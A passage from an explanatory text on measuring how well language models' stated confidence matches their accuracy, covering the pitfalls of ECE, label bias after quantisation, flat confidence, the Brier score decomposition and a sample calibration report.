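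It is debatable whether that makes the advantage spurious. By definition, a model that says 95% and is right 90% of the time is better calibrated than one that says 95% and is right 70%. The first two controls also select or weight answers by whether they were right, which can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated model with the example's confidences is right 82% of the time. If an evaluator reweighted its answers to match a model with 60% accuracy, its weighted mean confidence would be about 80%, and it would look overconfident by about 20 points. A reversal under ACE therefore does not show that the original ranking was wrong. Yang and colleagues call ACE a diagnostic framework and do not regard ECE as uninformative.

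The results may not hold on other test sets. A model that gives 95% confidence on every question will look well calibrated if the questions are easy and badly calibrated if they are hard. An evaluator can check for this by giving the more accurate model harder questions.

On small test sets, differences in accuracy also distort the comparison through chance. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, and one always reports 95% confidence while the other always reports 60%. On 100 items, their ECEs would average about 0.017 and 0.039. The first is lower because the proportion of correct answers varies less by chance when nearly all answers are right. Simulating each model's results under the assumption of perfect calibration shows how much of the gap in ECE to expect from this effect.

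### Leaning towards one label

The largest increase in ECE that Abbas and colleagues found came from a model that could barely do the task. SmolLM2-135M, an open model with 135 million parameters, answered yes-or-no questions, and its ECE rose by 0.154 after quantisation to 4 bits. Its probability of "Yes" hardly separated the questions whose answer was yes from the others, with AUROCs of 0.517 before quantisation and 0.553 after. But its share of yes answers fell from 58% to 19%, while the correct answer was yes 62% of the time.

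If a model can't tell which questions have the answer yes, its accuracy depends on how often it guesses yes. When 62% of the answers are yes, guessing yes 58% of the time would make it right on 0.58 × 0.62 + 0.42 × 0.38 = 52% of questions, and guessing yes 19% of the time would make it right on 43%. ECE can therefore rise even though the model is no worse at telling the questions apart. To check this explanation, Abbas and colleagues shifted the log-odds of "Yes" by a constant fitted on the other half of the items. The 0.154 increase in ECE became a decrease of 0.031. The second-largest increase, 0.037 for Llama-3.2-1B, became a decrease of 0.008, although that model could discriminate, with an AUROC of 0.77.

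The confidences were still wrong for anyone using the model without the correction. But the cause was a single shift towards "No", which is easy to correct and which ECE alone could not have shown. Abbas and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC alongside ECE and, for yes-or-no tasks, the share of each answer.

### Flat confidence

A model can also get a good ECE without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. In a benchmark posted on an online forum, six models estimated the number of species in groups of birds, with 54 items per model. GPT-4o had the best ECE because its nearly flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. The benchmark's creator considered this ranking misleading and acknowledged that the test was underpowered.

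The slope cannot be used to detect the problem, because it cannot be estimated when confidence is constant. Suppose a model reports 82% for every answer and is right 82% of the time. The log-odds of 82% are 1.52, so the regression only determines that a + 1.52b = 1.52, where a is the intercept and b is the slope. An intercept of 0 with a slope of 1 fits no better than an intercept of 1.52 with a slope of 0, or −1.52 with a slope of 2. In the score test, every L equals L̄, so W is zero and the slope's standard error is infinite.

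The 2024 preprint classifies ECE as strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected value. A model that reports the same confidence on every item provides a counterexample. On 100 items, a calibrated model with the example's four confidence levels has an expected ECE of 0.054, while one that always reports 82% and is right 82% of the time averages about 0.03. ECE would usually favour the second model, although its confidence is less informative.

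### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score does not reward flat confidence in this way, because it also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When a model uses a few confidence values, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + a(1 − a)

Here a is accuracy. The calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each confidence level and the share of answers right at that level. Separation is the weighted average of the squared differences between that share and overall accuracy. In the example, the score is 0.0107 − 0.0143 + 0.1771 = 0.1735. A model with the same accuracy that reported 77% confidence for every answer would score 0.1771, so the example's score is only about 2% better than that of a constant confidence.

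A Brier score alone does not show whether a model is poorly calibrated or fails to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose one model always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Another reports 100% on half its answers, all of them right, and 88% on the other half, of which 60% are right. Both have Brier scores of about 0.16. The first model is calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Recalibration would help only the second, which separates them well but is badly overconfident on half its answers.

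Recalibration can isolate the part of the Brier score due to calibration, because adjusting the intercept and a positive slope does not change the ranking of the predictions. In the ovarian cancer study, it lowered the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118 and left the AUROC at 0.911, so the whole improvement came from calibration. With a small test set, the evaluator should fit the adjustment on separate items, since fitting it on the test items exaggerates the improvement.

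The Brier score is most useful for choosing between models on the same questions, as the preprint notes.

### A model report

A report on the 100-item example could read as follows, if the evaluator had chosen the mean test and a margin of 10 points before seeing the marks:

The model answered 100 independent questions with 77% accuracy and a mean stated confidence of 82%, a gap of −5 points (approximate 95% interval −12 to +2). It answered 13 of 20 questions correctly at 60% confidence, 22 of 30 at 80%, 22 of 30 at 90% and 20 of 20 at 95%. The mean test did not reject calibration (exact p = 0.22), but it had 80% power only against gaps of about 10 points or more. The 90% interval for the gap, −11 to +1, extends below −10, so the data do not show calibration to within the 10-point margin. The calibration intercept, with the slope held at 1, was −0.35 (95% interval −0.84 to 0.15; negative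 means overconfident), and the slope was 0.67 (95% interval 0.10 to 1.24; below 1 means too extreme). ECE, with one bin per confidence value, was 0.09, compared with an average of 0.054 for a calibrated model. The AUROC was 0.66 and the Brier score was 0.174.
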